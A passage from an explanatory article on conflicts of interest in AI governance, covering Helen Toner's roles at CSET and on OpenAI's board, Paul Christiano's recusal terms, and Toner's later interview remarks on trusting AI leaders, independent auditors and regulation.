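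The companies' public rules mostly cover other situations. Anthropic's rules keep trustees from profiting, and Christiano's recusal keeps him from judging AI companies on the government's behalf. Neither covers what a director should do about research that criticises the company or praises a competitor. If CSET had applied Christiano's terms to Toner, she would have had to stay out of the company case study, a remedy that was open to her in 2023.

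But these terms suit a government evaluator better than a researcher. CAISI has other people who can test a model, and its results don't depend much on who does the testing. A think tank often hires someone specifically for their judgment of a few companies. If Toner had avoided all comparisons between AI developers while she sat on OpenAI's board, she would have given up a growing part of her field. So far, the only people who have kept both roles without a visible quarrel either publish little about the company or criticise the entire industry at once.

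### Toner after the board

Toner stayed at CSET after leaving OpenAI's board, so she now has only one of the two roles. She became interim executive director of the centre, which has about 50 people, in 2025 and is now its executive director. In her ChinaTalk interview, she said its core mission was intellectually independent research based on evidence and data. She also planned to expand its work on the most advanced AI systems, and said that most of her staff did not share the outlook of the AI safety community she came from.

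Toner can now publish on OpenAI without answering to its other directors, but she is not a neutral party. Readers of any CSET paper on the company will know that the centre's head once voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. Her staff face a milder version of the problem Fontaine's staff face, since a researcher who thinks OpenAI has behaved well might hesitate to tell her so.

She still stands by the vote. The day after the American midterm elections in November 2026, she spoke to Nilay Patel on The Verge's podcast Decoder. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), he asked whether she would make the same decision again, and she answered that of course she would and that the directors had known it would be painful. She also gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF the same short explanation as before, that the directors could no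 longer trust Altman.

On Decoder, however, she played down the question of whether he could be trusted. She said that if people's hopes for the future rested on one person being trustworthy, they were already in a bad position. She wanted different structures, and more people with more points of view taking part. The argument is slightly awkward coming from someone who once belonged to a small group with the power to remove him. But it fits her experience, since that power was little use when the staff and investors opposed using it.

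Toner has also stopped ranking the companies, at least in these interviews. When OpenAI delayed a model and paused some training in late September 2026, she called it a good decision. The host then asked how seriously OpenAI had taken safety, and she replied that this was not only a question about OpenAI and named Anthropic among the companies "locked in a race", according to the transcript in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*. On Decoder she criticised people in the AI safety community who call certain capabilities too dangerous to spread, because she thinks they underestimate how well society can adapt. She pointed out that hundreds of thousands of Americans have training that could help them make biological weapons, and there have been few attacks. These remarks don't settle whether she was biased towards Anthropic in 2023, but a loyal supporter would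 probably not have made them.

Instead of trust in a company's leader, she asks that the largest developers be required to disclose what they are building, how they make decisions and what risks they see. They should also have to admit independent auditors, who would test their systems and check whether the companies do what they claim. Christiano similarly wrote in his statement that people should judge AI developers, including OpenAI, by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Both proposals address a weakness in the CSET paper's praise of Anthropic, which rested on a decision that outsiders could not check.

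The NPR host, Steve Inskeep, told Toner that some smaller companies suspect their big competitors want regulation to keep them out. Toner answered that the rules should fall hardest on the companies building the most advanced systems, which would leave room for others to catch up. Inskeep also asked how auditors could police a company that was paying them. Toner conceded that auditors who are there voluntarily are "a little bit at the mercy of the company", and that a badly designed scheme would fail. She said the government should at least certify the auditors and the law should protect their access to information, and she cited aviation and car safety as industries where outside checks had worked.

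An auditor like this would face some of the same pressure as Toner, because a company can withhold information from a critical director or auditor, or look for a friendlier one. But an auditor's job is to report on the company, so nobody could call it disloyal to publish an unfavourable finding. The auditor also wouldn't need to win a board vote to keep the job if the law took the choice of auditor away from the company. Toner did not propose this in the interview, and government certification alone would still let a company choose the most lenient certified auditor.
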